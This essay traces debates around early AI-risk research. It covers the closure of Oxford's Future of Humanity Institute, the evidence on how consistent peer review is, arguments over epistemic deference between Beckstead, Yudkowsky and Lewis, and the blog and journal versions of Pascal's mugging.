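Sandberg recalls that the Institute's members then felt strongly constrained to write "academically legible" papers, sometimes on less relevant topics, to pay the bills and fit in with the university. Between November 2005 and July 2007 they produced 40 journal papers and had 32 more in preparation. Faculty members from outside the Institute sat on the panels that chose its researchers.

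Bostrom wanted to free his staff at the Future of Humanity Institute from as many academic obligations as he could. According to the journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, they did not have to teach and, over time, faced less and less pressure to publish in the traditional way. Sandberg says the Institute valued good ideas, intellectual honesty and curiosity about other disciplines, among other things, and played down "the normal academic game, credentials, mainstream acceptance". Researchers got contracts of two or three years, and the Institute offered extensions to only about 30% of them. This was demanding quality control, but it depended on the judgement of colleagues who shared the Institute's aims, whereas a journal's referees might think the whole subject misguided.

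Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the philosophy faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while at the Institute "the currency was cool ideas that could improve the world". This difference mattered more once donors who shared the Institute's priorities began to fund it. In 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy granted it £13.3 million. The donation behind the grant was the largest in the faculty's history at the time, but a large part went unspent because the faculty had too few administrators to handle hiring and later froze it. Staff invented a unit of bureaucracy, "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small grant into their account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

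The faculty stopped the Future of Humanity Institute from hiring and raising money in 2020. The AI governance team, by then the Institute's largest, left the university in 2021 to escape such restrictions. Late in 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the Institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, the Institute blamed "administrative headwinds".

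That is mostly the staff's account. Ough tried to get the other side, but the faculty's chair declined an interview and the university repeated a general statement. *Asterisk*, which published his article, discloses that it receives money from Open Philanthropy, which was the Institute's biggest donor. He still reports plenty of criticism of the Institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had once worked there, wrote that it constantly suffered badly for being uncooperative. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 in a letter saying that Bostrom put his own research ahead of relations with the university.

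In January 2023 Bostrom apologized for a 1996 email in which he had made a racist claim about intelligence. The university suspended him while it investigated, then told him in August that it did not consider him a racist. He says the university told him that the email played no part in the closure of the Institute, which it simply lacked the capacity to manage.

Sandberg accepts some of the blame. He writes that the Institute neglected university politics and several times misjudged how the rest of the university would take its messages. "When epistemic and communicative practices diverge too much, misunderstandings proliferate," he adds. Neither he nor Ough suggests that the faculty found mistakes in the research, so the closure is poor evidence about the quality of that research.

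### An institute that aimed at journals

The Global Priorities Institute, a second Oxford institute with similar interests, worked in a more conventional way. It described its work as foundational academic research on how to do the most good, using the tools of philosophy, economics and psychology. It opened in 2018 under the philosopher Hilary Greaves. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, the economist Eva Vivalt, who later took over as director, credited Greaves with building a community of academic philosophers and economists around these questions.

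Researchers and affiliates of the Global Priorities Institute published in *Ethics*, *Noûs*, *The Journal of Philosophy*, *Econometrica* and the *American Economic Review*. They also issued working papers, so people could read and criticize an argument long before a journal accepted it. The institute's final list of publications includes papers on how AI might take power from humanity, as well as David Thorstad's critique of the idea of an intelligence explosion.

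Ough called the Global Priorities Institute "less zany than FHI and more academically legible", and took its survival as a sign that such an institute could operate within the faculty's bureaucracy. But the institute closed at the end of July 2025, without giving a reason in its public notice.

### The case for peer review

In 2023 Thorstad, who had worked at the Global Priorities Institute, defended peer review on his blog while criticizing effective altruists for relying too heavily on unreviewed posts. He argued that few readers can tell whether a specialist article is sound and original. Journals recruit some of these readers as reviewers, hide their names so that they can speak freely, and let them block a paper or demand changes.

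Forum commenters choose themselves and often haven't spent years on the subject. They usually write under their own names or familiar pseudonyms, for readers who mostly share the author's outlook, and Thorstad thought this would discourage harsh criticism. Authors sometimes revise a post after publication, as Yudkowsky did when he added Nick Tarleton's comment to his essay on science, but nobody can make them.

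Thorstad applied the same standard to his own blog. He spent perhaps four hours on a post and about four months on a journal paper, so he advised readers to stop reading the blog and read the academic research on peer review instead.

Some of that research consists of opinion surveys. In one by Mark Ware, 93% of researchers disagreed that peer review was unnecessary, and 89% said it had improved their last published paper. The respondents had built careers within the system, and the second figure covers only published papers. Still, they had seen their own drafts before and after review, so they were well placed to notice an improvement.

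Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared reviewers' scores with later results for research projects that the US National Institutes of Health had funded over several decades. Projects with better scores tended to produce more publications and citations. Li and Agha couldn't include rejected proposals, since nobody knows what those scientists would have done with the money. They may therefore have underestimated how well reviewers separate good proposals from hopeless ones.

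Card and DellaVigna (2020), in *What Do Editors Maximize?*, tracked rejected papers as well as accepted ones. They matched anonymized submissions at four leading economics journals with later citations. Referees' recommendations strongly predicted a paper's later citations, and editors followed the recommendations closely.

Citations show that other researchers noticed a paper, but not that it was right. Hundreds of researchers can cite a paper just to explain its mistakes. Publication in a famous journal also attracts readers, which Card and DellaVigna had to allow for in their model. Citations are especially weak evidence for a claim about what machines will do decades from now, because the people citing it can't check it any better than the referees could.

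Reputation makes citations even harder to interpret. In a 2017 version of the same study, Card and DellaVigna found that when referees rated two papers equally, the one by the more prolific author tended to get more citations. Referees may have been harder on well-known authors, or readers may cite them too readily. Card and DellaVigna asked specialists how many citations each paper in a matched pair deserved and found no sign that prolific authors got too many.

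A controlled experiment at a computer science conference in 2017 found the opposite. Reviewers who could see the authors' names favoured famous people and prestigious institutions more than reviewers who couldn't, according to *Publishing Without Journals* (2026), a paper that argues for replacing journals with an open archive. Philosophy journals usually hide the author's name, which should reduce this bias, though a referee in a small field can often guess who wrote the paper.

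### When two committees judge the same papers

Researchers can test the consistency of peer review by giving one paper to two sets of reviewers. In a study published in 1982, the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted twelve published articles to the journals that had printed them, replacing the authors' prestigious affiliations with obscure, invented ones. According to *Publishing Without Journals*, only three of 38 editors and reviewers recognized the resubmissions. Nine of the articles went through review again, and the journals rejected eight, mostly for serious flaws in method. But Peters and Ceci had changed the affiliations as well as the reviewers, so it is hard to separate the effect of snobbery from that of chance. Twelve articles is also a small sample.

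Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran a larger and cleaner experiment in 2014, when they chaired NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Conferences in this field review full papers much as journals do. Cortes and Lawrence picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and sent each to two independent committees. Before seeing the results, Cortes guessed that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence guessed 20%.

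Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the decisions on the 166 papers that completed the process:

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee 2 accepted** | 22 | 22 |
| **Committee 2 rejected** | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%, close to what Cortes had expected. They agreed on the other 74%, whereas committees choosing at random would have agreed on about 64%. Most of the papers they agreed on were ones they both rejected. Committee 1 accepted half of the 44 papers that Committee 2 accepted, so with different reviewers, about half of the papers at the conference would have been different.

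We can also use the table to treat acceptance by Committee 1 as a test of what Committee 2 would decide. Committee 1 accepted 50% of the papers that Committee 2 accepted and 17% of those that Committee 2 rejected. Acceptance by Committee 1 therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 3, the same as the test in Yudkowsky's medical example, where most people who tested positive were still healthy.

Nobody can calculate the ratio for sound and unsound papers, because there is no definitive record of which papers are sound, and agreement between committees can't replace one. Cortes and Lawrence point out that if both committees had simply chosen the papers with the most references, their decisions would have been consistent but not correct.

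Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the disagreement to individual judgement. Once they had corrected for reviewers who marked everyone high or low, about half of the variation in scores came from differences between papers that reviewers agreed on. The other half came from the particular reviewer's opinion of the particular paper. Averaging several scores should help, though each extra reviewer adds less than the last. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026), a study of another machine-learning conference, relates this to the Spearman–Brown formula. If r is the correlation between two single reviewers' scores, then the average scores of two separate panels with m reviewers each should correlate at

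m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If r is 0.5, the formula gives 0.75 for panels of three and only 0.86 for panels of six. The two committees in 2014 had at least three reviewers for each paper, but their average scores correlated at just 0.55. This may be because the formula assumes that reviewers make errors independently, whereas reviewers who discuss a paper may lead one another to the same error.

Seven years after the conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often the papers had been cited. Among 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores were almost unrelated to later citations, with a correlation of 0.05. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones. Part of the difference between the two groups may arise because nearly all accepted papers have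 high scores, and a narrow range of scores makes any relationship harder to detect.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The conference had grown roughly fivefold, but the results were much the same. The committees disagreed about 23% of the papers, compared with the 35% expected by chance, and a second round of review would again have changed about half of the list of accepted papers.

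Estimates from ordinary reviews support the same conclusion. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, modelled the reviews of 36,113 papers at another conference and estimated that two committees would disagree on 20 to 25% of them. Individual reviewers are less consistent. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) covers 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, in fields from physics to the social sciences. When one reviewer preferred one of two papers, an independent reviewer agreed 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

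None of this shows that open comment would do better, because the researchers didn't post the same papers on a forum to see which mistakes its readers caught. A fair trial would give referees and forum users the same manuscripts, some with deliberate errors in the argument, and count both the errors each group found and the sound arguments it wrongly rejected.

### Selectivity and delay in philosophy

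The experiments didn't involve philosophy papers, and peer review could work better or worse for those. Referees can check whether a philosophical argument is valid without repeating any laboratory work, but they may disagree more about whether its premises are plausible or its topic is worthwhile.

Philosophy journals are also far more selective than these conferences. Many reject over 90% of submissions, and *Ethics* accepts a smaller share than *Science* or *Nature*. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded from their data that a more selective conference would also be more arbitrary. When several good papers compete for one place, a referee's taste can easily decide which is accepted.

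The philosopher Jason Stanley once pointed out that his book on knowledge was the fifth most cited work since 2000 in the four most prestigious philosophy journals. The book grew out of a paper that three of those journals had rejected. Some philosophers took this as evidence that referees can't recognize good work.

A defender of the journals has replied that later readers had evidence the referees lacked, because they knew that a respected publisher had accepted the book and that many specialists thought it worth discussing. Stanley may also have improved the argument between the paper and the book. This is a reasonable defence of the referees, but it also means that a published work gets some of its authority from having been published.

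Rejection also delays publication, because philosophers normally submit a paper to only one journal at a time. If each journal takes four months to decide and has a 10% chance of accepting, a paper has about a 52% chance of being accepted within seven attempts (1 − 0.9^7), and seven attempts would take 28 months. Real chances vary with the quality of the paper, and helpful referees may improve it between submissions. But anyone worried about a fast-moving technology might reasonably want criticism sooner.

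When Bostrom turned to AI, he found ways to get criticism outside journal peer review. In 2009 he began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*. A study group discussed the work in progress, and people at a conference in January 2011 received an early manuscript. The book came out in 2014, after five years of criticism from readers who mostly knew whose work they were reading, unlike a journal's referees.

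## Written disputes over how far to defer to others

Someone who reads a good argument for an unpopular claim has to weigh it against the fact that most competent people don't accept the claim. Epistemic deference means moving one's beliefs toward those of competent people because they hold them. Anyone worried about AI in the early 2010s had to decide how much to defer, because few respected people outside the two groups shared the worry. A reader who deferred completely would have dropped the subject, however convincing the arguments seemed.

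### Beckstead's proposal

In *Common sense as a prior* (August 2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who later worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, advised LessWrong readers to believe what "a broad coalition of trustworthy people" would believe if those people had the reader's evidence and were trying to be accurate. He called the coalition's combined standards "elite common sense".

To follow the rule, you first find out what trustworthy people think about the question. Then you list the information and analysis you can add. Finally, you work out what those people would think of your additions, and adopt a similar view.

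Beckstead wanted readers to pick trustworthy people by signs that almost anyone would accept, such as academic or business success, because people who impress us personally often share our blind spots. As a rough guide, he suggested the top tenth of people with an Ivy League-standard education.

The third step is demanding. Suppose the elite gives a claim odds of 1 to 100, and you have seen evidence that you consider 100 times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. You would calculate that the odds are now even. Beckstead's rule lets you adopt those odds only if the elite, knowing what you know, would also put the likelihood ratio at 100.

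Beckstead recommended testing an unusual view by trying to convince a broad range of impressive people. Beating them in argument isn't enough, because a brilliant creationist could easily out-argue an ordinary student who believes in evolution, and the student should hardly change his mind. Beckstead also gave more weight to what people believe than to their reasons. Villagers in Java treated night blindness by dripping juice from roasted lamb's liver into children's eyes, then fed the children the liver. The vitamin A in the liver helped, though the villagers didn't regard eating it as part of the treatment.

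Philosophers had been debating a simpler version of the problem. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic divide a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. On a conciliatory view, each should now be much less sure. On the strictest version, the equal-weight view, each should give the other's answer as much weight as his own. On a steadfast view, a friend who did the sum correctly may stay confident, because the disagreement doesn't change which answer the figures on the bill support. Beckstead placed himself near the equal-weight view, but he offered practical guidelines that allowed exceptions, and he cared more about the way trustworthy people reason than about their current opinions.

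He was a trained philosopher writing for a forum of amateurs, and he expected his framework to make people more sceptical of most philosophical arguments, since few of them can persuade a broad coalition. He expected it to have the same effect on plans for doing good that "seem weird". Many of his ideas came from Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had published an assessment of the case for AI risk the year before, and Muehlhauser gave feedback on the draft. The dispute that followed doesn't divide neatly into Oxford and LessWrong.

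### The objections, and the return of many worlds

Wei Dai, a LessWrong regular who knew cryptography, gave the example of BD+, a copy-protection system for Blu-ray discs. The companies behind Blu-ray had reportedly paid several million dollars for it, and one analyst expected it to last ten years. Someone broke it within a month of the first protected discs' release. Wei Dai suspected that most cryptographers privately thought such systems were hopeless, but that the consultants had no incentive to say so. He therefore wanted to treat elite opinion as evidence rather than as a starting point. If consultants would approve a weak system as readily as a strong one, their approval has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it is no evidence that the system is strong.

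Beckstead answered that the executives hadn't known what the relevant experts thought, and that his method could give the wrong answer in such a case. He claimed only that elite common sense is more reliable than most individuals are on their own.

Yudkowsky worried instead that people would redefine the elite whenever it gave an embarrassing answer. He imagined asking only physicists who accept many worlds what they thought about AI risk. He would see this as a sensible way to find good reasoners, much like the list of settled questions he had once proposed for telling an Einstein from a crank, but somebody else would see it as "cherry-picking of gullible physicists". He thought "take your best guess" about whom to trust might be a more honest summary of the rule. Beckstead replied that belief in many worlds isn't a widely accepted sign of trustworthiness, and that people should choose their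 signs in advance and stick to them.

Yudkowsky also asked what the framework implied about quantum mechanics. He wrote that he would happily start from an elite prior of about 40% that there is only one world, then lower it to below 1% on the strength of the arguments. Beckstead did his own calculation, starting from a poll in which 18% of 33 physicists had chosen many worlds, or odds of about 1 to 4.6. He judged that the arguments, together with the opinions of people who impressed him, favoured many worlds by between 5 to 1 and 30 to 1, which gave it a probability of roughly 50 to 85%.

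Another commenter pointed out that the poll seemed to come from a meeting organized by a supporter of the rival Copenhagen interpretation. At a meeting organized by Max Tegmark, who favours many worlds, about 19 of 52 votes went to many worlds and 2 to Copenhagen. If Beckstead had started from that poll, the same arguments would have raised his probability for many worlds to between 74% and 95%. Yudkowsky was content with Beckstead's actual numbers, but still not with his method.

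Jonah Sinick, a mathematician, thought 99% was far too confident, because it would mean being right in 99 of every 100 comparable disputes with some of the best physicists alive. He recalled that the mathematician Don Zagier had needed about fifteen minutes to find a crucial weakness in an analogy Sinick had been exploring for six months. Muehlhauser thought it quite feasible to reason better than most top physicists on questions outside their own work, because few of them had studied the research on good reasoning.

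One reader asked Yudkowsky whether it worried him that three LessWrong users who knew physics thought his essays misrepresented the case against many worlds. He said no, because the argument was clear-cut and some people in any group will resist a sound one. Someone defended him by noting that two of the three also disagreed with him about more basic matters. But Yudkowsky had earlier been reassured when thousands of readers didn't tell him that his physics was wrong, and if he counts competent readers' silence as evidence for his argument, he also has to count their objections as evidence against it.

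His main concern was AI. He said he had chosen physics because people most expected experts in that field to be sane, and he hoped the example would break that trust. If leading physicists couldn't get the many-worlds question right, he saw no reason to expect leading AI researchers to get a harder question right when the correct answer might lose them tenure.

Beckstead replied that physicists lose almost nothing by choosing the wrong interpretation, since all of them make the same predictions, and that people think harder when mistakes have serious consequences. He added that, by Yudkowsky's reasoning, the framers of the American constitution should have botched it, because they too had to reason philosophically without quick feedback. Another reader asked Beckstead what he would expect to see if amateurs usually did botch constitutions. Beckstead had only an overall impression that many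 governments are fairly good.

Yudkowsky and Beckstead disagreed less by the end. Yudkowsky accepted that it would be "a grave warning sign" if he couldn't convince any physicists of his views on AI. This test is much easier to pass than Beckstead's, which requires convincing a broad coalition. Yudkowsky conceded that many bad ideas convince a few physicists, so failing his test is much stronger evidence against a claim than passing it is in favour.

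Neither test works on people who won't listen. One reader asked what to conclude when respected people just giggle at an idea, which was a common reaction to AI risk at the time. Beckstead suggested that they might not see the idea as relevant to their current concerns, or that nobody had presented it to them well. Either could happen even if the idea were true, so laughter is weaker evidence against it than a considered rejection.

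### Combining ten opinions

Even people who agree to defer need a rule for combining opinions that differ. Suppose ten people estimate the chance of a catastrophe. One says 50% and the other nine say 1%. The plain average is

(50% + 9 × 1%) / 10 = 5.9%

The geometric mean of the odds gives another answer. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and 1% is odds of 1/99. Multiply the ten odds together and take the tenth root:

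(1 × (1/99)^9)^(1/10) = (1/99)^0.9 ≈ 0.016

Converted back to a probability, this is about 1.6%. The median, the middle of the ten estimates, is 1%.

Which mean is better depends on why the ten disagree. If exactly one of them understands the problem and you can't tell which, the plain average is right, because there is a one in ten chance that the true risk is 50%. If all ten are reading the same evidence with some random error, the geometric mean makes more sense, since it averages their judgements of how strong the evidence is.

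A single alarmist can pull the plain average too high. Beckstead compared this to having 100 programs value a share, 99 of which agree with the market price while one returns a hundred times as much. The average would be about twice the market price, which nobody should believe. A single very confident sceptic can pull the geometric mean too low. If one of the nine says one in a million instead of 1%, the geometric mean falls from 1.6% to 0.6%, while the plain average barely moves, and if one of them says zero, the geometric mean becomes zero.

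A critic of Beckstead's post thought discounting outliers was "visibly motivated by conformity". He was willing to reduce their influence, for instance with a geometric mean, but wanted people to investigate the disagreement urgently. Beckstead largely agreed. The rationalist Anna Salamon had since persuaded him that exploring such a disagreement was probably more important than getting the short-term answer right.

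The choice of whose opinions to count can matter even more than the choice of rule:

| Opinions counted | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| One person at 50%, 99 at 1% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| One person at 50%, nine at 1% | 5.9% | 1.6% |
| Five people at 50%, five at 1% | 25.5% | 9.1% |

No one in the table changes their mind about the evidence. The first row might be a survey of a whole profession, and the last a workshop for people who already work on the problem. A group that defers to others therefore settles much of what it believes about AI risk when it decides whom to ask and how to average their answers, before anyone has examined an argument. Such a group, like a journal editor looking for referees on AI risk, will find that most people who know the subject already took it seriously.

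Taking any of these averages also means assuming that people mostly share the same evidence. Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) repeats an example from the programmer Hal Finney in which two people have different evidence. Someone flips two coins and shows each person a different one, then asks them to estimate the chance that both are heads. Each sees heads and says 50%. The average is 50%, but after hearing each other's estimates, they can both be certain that both coins are heads, since either of them would have said zero on seeing tails.

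### Whether elites would handle AI well

A few months before Beckstead's post, Muehlhauser asked directly whether elites could be trusted to handle the creation of AI in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013). If they could, special efforts of the kind Bostrom and Yudkowsky were calling for might be unnecessary.

He set out an argument for hope, using a structure from Carl Shulman. Elites are likely to take safety measures if they see clear signs that powerful AI is coming, as they did with asteroids. Such signs are likely, because performance in fields such as speech and vision mostly improves smoothly. If elites take these measures, they will work. Leaders can find good experts by simple means such as Nobel prizes, and early AI systems might help make later ones safe.

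Muehlhauser doubted all three steps. He thought that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning and that the chance of AI arriving without visible signs was above 10%, and he expected the safety measures to be insufficient. Even if visible signs had a 90% chance and the other two steps 80% each, the chance of all three holding would be only about 58%.

In a follow-up of 15 June 2013, *Elites and AI*, he answered "probably not" and presented other people's opinions, which he said represented no particular group. He also listened to dozens of audiobooks at double speed and posted passages on how governments and companies had handled nuclear weapons, financial markets and secret wars. This gave him many concrete cases, but the sample was probably biased, because authors write about near-disasters and scandals more often than about officials who quietly prevented one.

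Sinick was more optimistic. He noted that countries had built many thousands of nuclear weapons but used only two in war. He also argued that an AI disaster would threaten people alive today, so leaders would want to prevent it even if they cared nothing for future generations. Brian Tomasik, who writes about ethics and suffering, warned against inferring elites' beliefs from their behaviour. They might ignore AI because they dislike gambling on small probabilities rather than because they think the danger is negligible. Sinick pointed out that people had acted on a small chance of extinction by searching for dangerous asteroids. Another commenter replied that asteroids are easier to take seriously because an impact has caused mass extinction before.

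### Lewis and Yudkowsky in 2017

The argument resumed in late 2017, when Gregory Lewis and Yudkowsky published opposite recommendations within weeks of each other. Lewis, who was researching catastrophic biological risks, argued that you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of any other equally competent person. He concluded that in most cases you should believe whatever the relevant experts agree on and have little confidence where they disagree.

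He argued from symmetry, using an example in which Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other everything they noticed. Adam still thinks there is an 80% chance that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice thinks there is a 40% chance. An outsider who knows only this should say 60%, because he has no reason to favour either of them. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are equally reliable, so they should say 60% too. If Adam then raises his estimate because of the leaf shapes that impressed him, he counts them twice, since his 80% already took them into account.

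Averaging also reduces error. If people's errors are independent, the average of ten estimates has about a third of the error of a single estimate. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average still has more than 70% of the error of a single estimate, however many people contribute.

Lewis's strongest arguments were against people who explain why the experts are wrong. He wanted them to answer the question "How are you better?" He argued that economists may have ideological biases, but amateurs may too, and they know less economics. Even a drug company that cares only about profit, he added, finds it easier to sell a drug that works. He compared the most admired contrarians to venture capitalists, whose bold guesses succeed more often than chance but still usually fail. He accepted that someone who thinks she has new evidence may be right, and suggested that she and a sceptic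 pay an expert to read her case and bet on whether the expert would change his mind.

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* attacked this kind of modesty. In the first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he defended his criticism of the Bank of Japan, which he thought was creating too little money. Someone might object that the bank's economists probably knew something he didn't, perhaps that an ageing population made growth impossible. Yudkowsky called arguments like this "modest epistemology", and one of his examples came from the head of an effective altruist organization.

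He answered that trust should depend on incentives. Amateurs can rarely beat the stock market, because anyone who spots a wrong price can make money by trading on it, and the trades correct the price. But nobody can get rich by correcting a central bank, and its governors may gain little personally from a better policy. An amateur can therefore side with the bank's expert critics without being cleverer than its governors, as long as he sees that nothing forces the governors to be right.

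The two writers agree about markets. Lewis's opening example is a mother who wants to bet against Google shares, and Yudkowsky would have told her not to. They disagree about how many other institutions resemble a market, and about how well an outsider can tell. Even if bad incentives show that experts could do better, a critic needs separate evidence of doing better than they do. Yudkowsky himself warned in *Living in an Inadequate World* that building a general model of where society fails is "a pretty perilous undertaking". He had treated a fungal complaint with an imported product after doctors missed the cause. A reader pointed out that doctors often treat the most likely cause first and rely on the patient to come back if that fails. When Yudkowsky tried the product, he already knew that the usual treatment had failed, which gave him a large advantage over the first doctor.

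*Book review* (2017), on the blog Bayesian Investor, placed him between the mainstream's excessive respect for institutions and the cynicism of most outsiders. The book prompted another blogger to write *Epistemic modesty* (2017). After finishing it, the blogger found that Lewis had made very similar points a few days earlier.

Yudkowsky also objected that strict modesty would require an atheist to take God's existence seriously, because so many people believe in it. Lewis accepted this and put the probability at 10%, after discounting believers who had copied one another and philosophers of religion who had chosen the subject because they already believed. These adjustments are reasonable, but he had to use his own judgement to make them. Shulman had challenged him on this point, suggesting that strong modesty leads either to absurd probabilities or to covertly abandoning the method.

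The same difficulty affects AI risk. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s wondering whether a vastly more powerful explosive is possible. Experts on explosives would say no, and the physicists of the Manhattan Project would say yes. Before the bomb existed, an outsider had to understand some of the physics to know which group to ask. In 2017 it was similarly unclear whether someone asking about uncontrollable machines should consult AI researchers, economists, or the few people who had studied that question. Lewis suggests working out for yourself which considerations matter and then deferring to experts on how strong each one is. This would help with AI, but only on the considerations that experts had studied.

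Lewis concedes that only a minority of professional epistemologists share his view on deference. If he deferred to them, he would have to give it up, so he exempts the rule from itself. The philosopher Daoust reports that many epistemologists think people must be somewhat immodest about their own standards, because anyone who thinks another standard is more likely to lead to the truth should switch to it. But a person who always defers can meet this requirement if she thinks deferring is the most reliable standard available.

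### Deferring to one's own group

Lewis thought that effective altruists and rationalists deferred too little to outsiders and too much to one another. He described "agreement approaching fawning obeisance" to a few thought leaders. Beckstead had seen a similar problem in 2013. When some readers met a brilliant advocate of a very strange view, they moved halfway toward it and believed they were being humble. He told them to weigh everyone else's opinions too, which would usually leave them close to their original view.

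Deference within a group can also make its agreement look stronger than it is. Suppose Adam thinks a claim is 80% likely, while Beatrice and Charlie, working alone, each think it is 40% likely. The average is 53%. But if Beatrice first moves halfway toward Adam and reports 60%, the average rises to 60%, because Adam's opinion now counts one and a half times. Lewis recommends keeping two estimates, one based on your own judgment ("by my lights") and one that allows for other people's views. The first is usually more useful to report. A reader of *In defence of epistemic modesty* traced this practice to a 2008 discussion that Finney started and that Yudkowsky and Salamon joined, so the advocates of modesty took it from the rationalists.

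A later comment on *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes simulations of a crowd guessing a cow's weight one after another. Each person mixes their own observation with the average of the earlier guesses. The more they defer, the more slowly the crowd approaches the true weight. If they weight the two equally, the first person's observation makes up three quarters of the average of the first two guesses.

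More recently, an economist writing on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed that members decide when to trust their own community by looking at how an unusual belief arose. If members began with ordinary opinions and changed them after research, others have reason to follow. If members held the belief from the start, the community's agreement is a reason to move back toward what outsiders think.

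The economist illustrated this with a population that is half sceptics, who initially give a claim a probability of 1/3, and half enthusiasts, who initially give it 1/2. A researcher studies the claim. There is a 10% chance that her results justify raising anyone's probability by 1/6, a 10% chance that they justify lowering it by 1/6, and an 80% chance that they show nothing. She ends at 1/2. She could be an enthusiast who learned nothing or a sceptic who found good evidence, and the first is eight times as likely. A sceptic who can't tell which she is should therefore raise his own probability by only a ninth of 1/6, to about 35%. If he knows that she began as a sceptic, he should raise it to 50%.

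The economist also criticized the common practice of trusting Yudkowsky over Mark Zuckerberg about AI because Zuckerberg hasn't studied the arguments. The economist argued that Zuckerberg could have become worried just from learning that someone who had studied them for decades was worried, so the fact that he didn't is some evidence against worrying. Similarly, Sikh scholars can't dismiss everyone else's disbelief merely because they know the arguments for Sikhism better.

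One critic replied that people shouldn't use such blended probabilities to make decisions. Suppose you think your plan has a 90% chance of earning $1,000, while experts give it a 10% chance of earning $100. Averaging the chances and the prizes separately makes the plan worth 50% of $550, or $275, while averaging each side's overall valuation, $900 and $10, makes it worth $455. The critic is right about the arithmetic, but giving each side's whole view a 50% chance of being correct also produces $455. People should therefore combine whole views rather than separate numbers. The same applies to AI, since someone who thinks disaster likely may also think that safety research would do a lot of good.

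Applying the economist's rule to AI risk requires knowing what people thought before they read the arguments. Someone who joined the community because dangerous machines already seemed plausible adds little evidence by agreeing that the risk is real, and a sceptic who changed her mind after months of study adds more, although a head count would weight them equally.

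## Ideas that exist both as a blog post and as a journal article

A few ideas from these years exist both in a version the author posted online and in one that academic editors accepted. Yudkowsky originated two of them, a puzzle about tiny probabilities and a theory of rational choice. The third is MacAskill's argument about whether our time matters more than any other, which he posted on a forum and later published in a book. Three hand-picked examples can't show what usually happens, but they show some of what each format can add or lose.

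### Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should bet on God's existence, because even a small chance of infinite happiness is worth more than anything they might give up. Yudkowsky described a version with finite stakes in *Pascal's Mugging*, which he posted on Overcoming Bias in October 2007. In it, a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it.

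The arrows are a way of writing very large numbers. 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^...)), with that many threes. 3^^^^3 is far larger again, though it takes only six characters to write.

Under the prior that Yudkowsky later used to defend the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, each extra bit in the shortest program for a hypothesis halves its probability. A program needs very few bits to specify 3^^^^3, so adding victims to the threat barely lowers its probability. Yudkowsky imagined a probability with a string of zeros after the decimal point as long as the Bible. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by that probability still gives practically 3^^^^3 expected deaths, so someone who simply maximizes expected value should pay.

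Yudkowsky wouldn't have paid the mugger, and he trusted his refusal more than the calculation in favor of paying. He worried that, while a person can dismiss the mugger, an AI that followed the calculation strictly might neglect everyone on Earth because of some absurdly improbable threat. He considered giving a lower prior to hypotheses that require a lot of computation. But that rule would imply that the galaxies are probably lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop requires less computation. He had no satisfactory answer, and offered the problem to "any analytic philosophers who might happen to read Overcoming Bias".

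In the comments, one reader thought that paying was as likely to kill people as refusing, so the two possibilities would cancel out. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, and that with numbers this large, even the slightest imbalance is enough. Hanson proposed what Wikipedia's article *Pascal's mugging* calls a "leverage penalty". If one person controls the fate of N others, only about one person in N can be in that position, so the prior should shrink in proportion to N. Threatening more people then no longer raises the expected number of deaths. Yudkowsky objected that this could lead people to dismiss such a claim even when it was probable enough to take seriously.

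Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a three-page dialogue, *Pascal's mugging*, for the philosophy journal *Analysis*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet tonight and promises to bring him much more money tomorrow. Pascal thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting back ten times what the wallet holds, but a much lower chance of getting back 2,000 times as much, because he doubts the man has that much money. The mugger then claims to be a magician from the Seventh Dimension who can grant any number of happy days.

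Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers, and will use them to keep any promise he makes, at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so Pascal's expected gain is

1,000 quadrillion / 10 quadrillion − 1 = 99 happy days

He hands over the wallet.

Bostrom made the puzzle much easier to follow. Readers need only simple arithmetic, and Pascal states his assumptions: he isn't averse to risk, doesn't discount the future, and thinks 2,000 happy days exactly twice as good as 1,000. But Bostrom left out the argument for the most important step. Pascal sensibly begins by believing the mugger less as the promises grow, but he loses because he then agrees to a single probability that covers promises of any size. Yudkowsky had given a reason why the probability can't shrink fast enough to offset the larger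 promises. People who read only the dialogue don't see this reason, so they may decide that Pascal should never have agreed.

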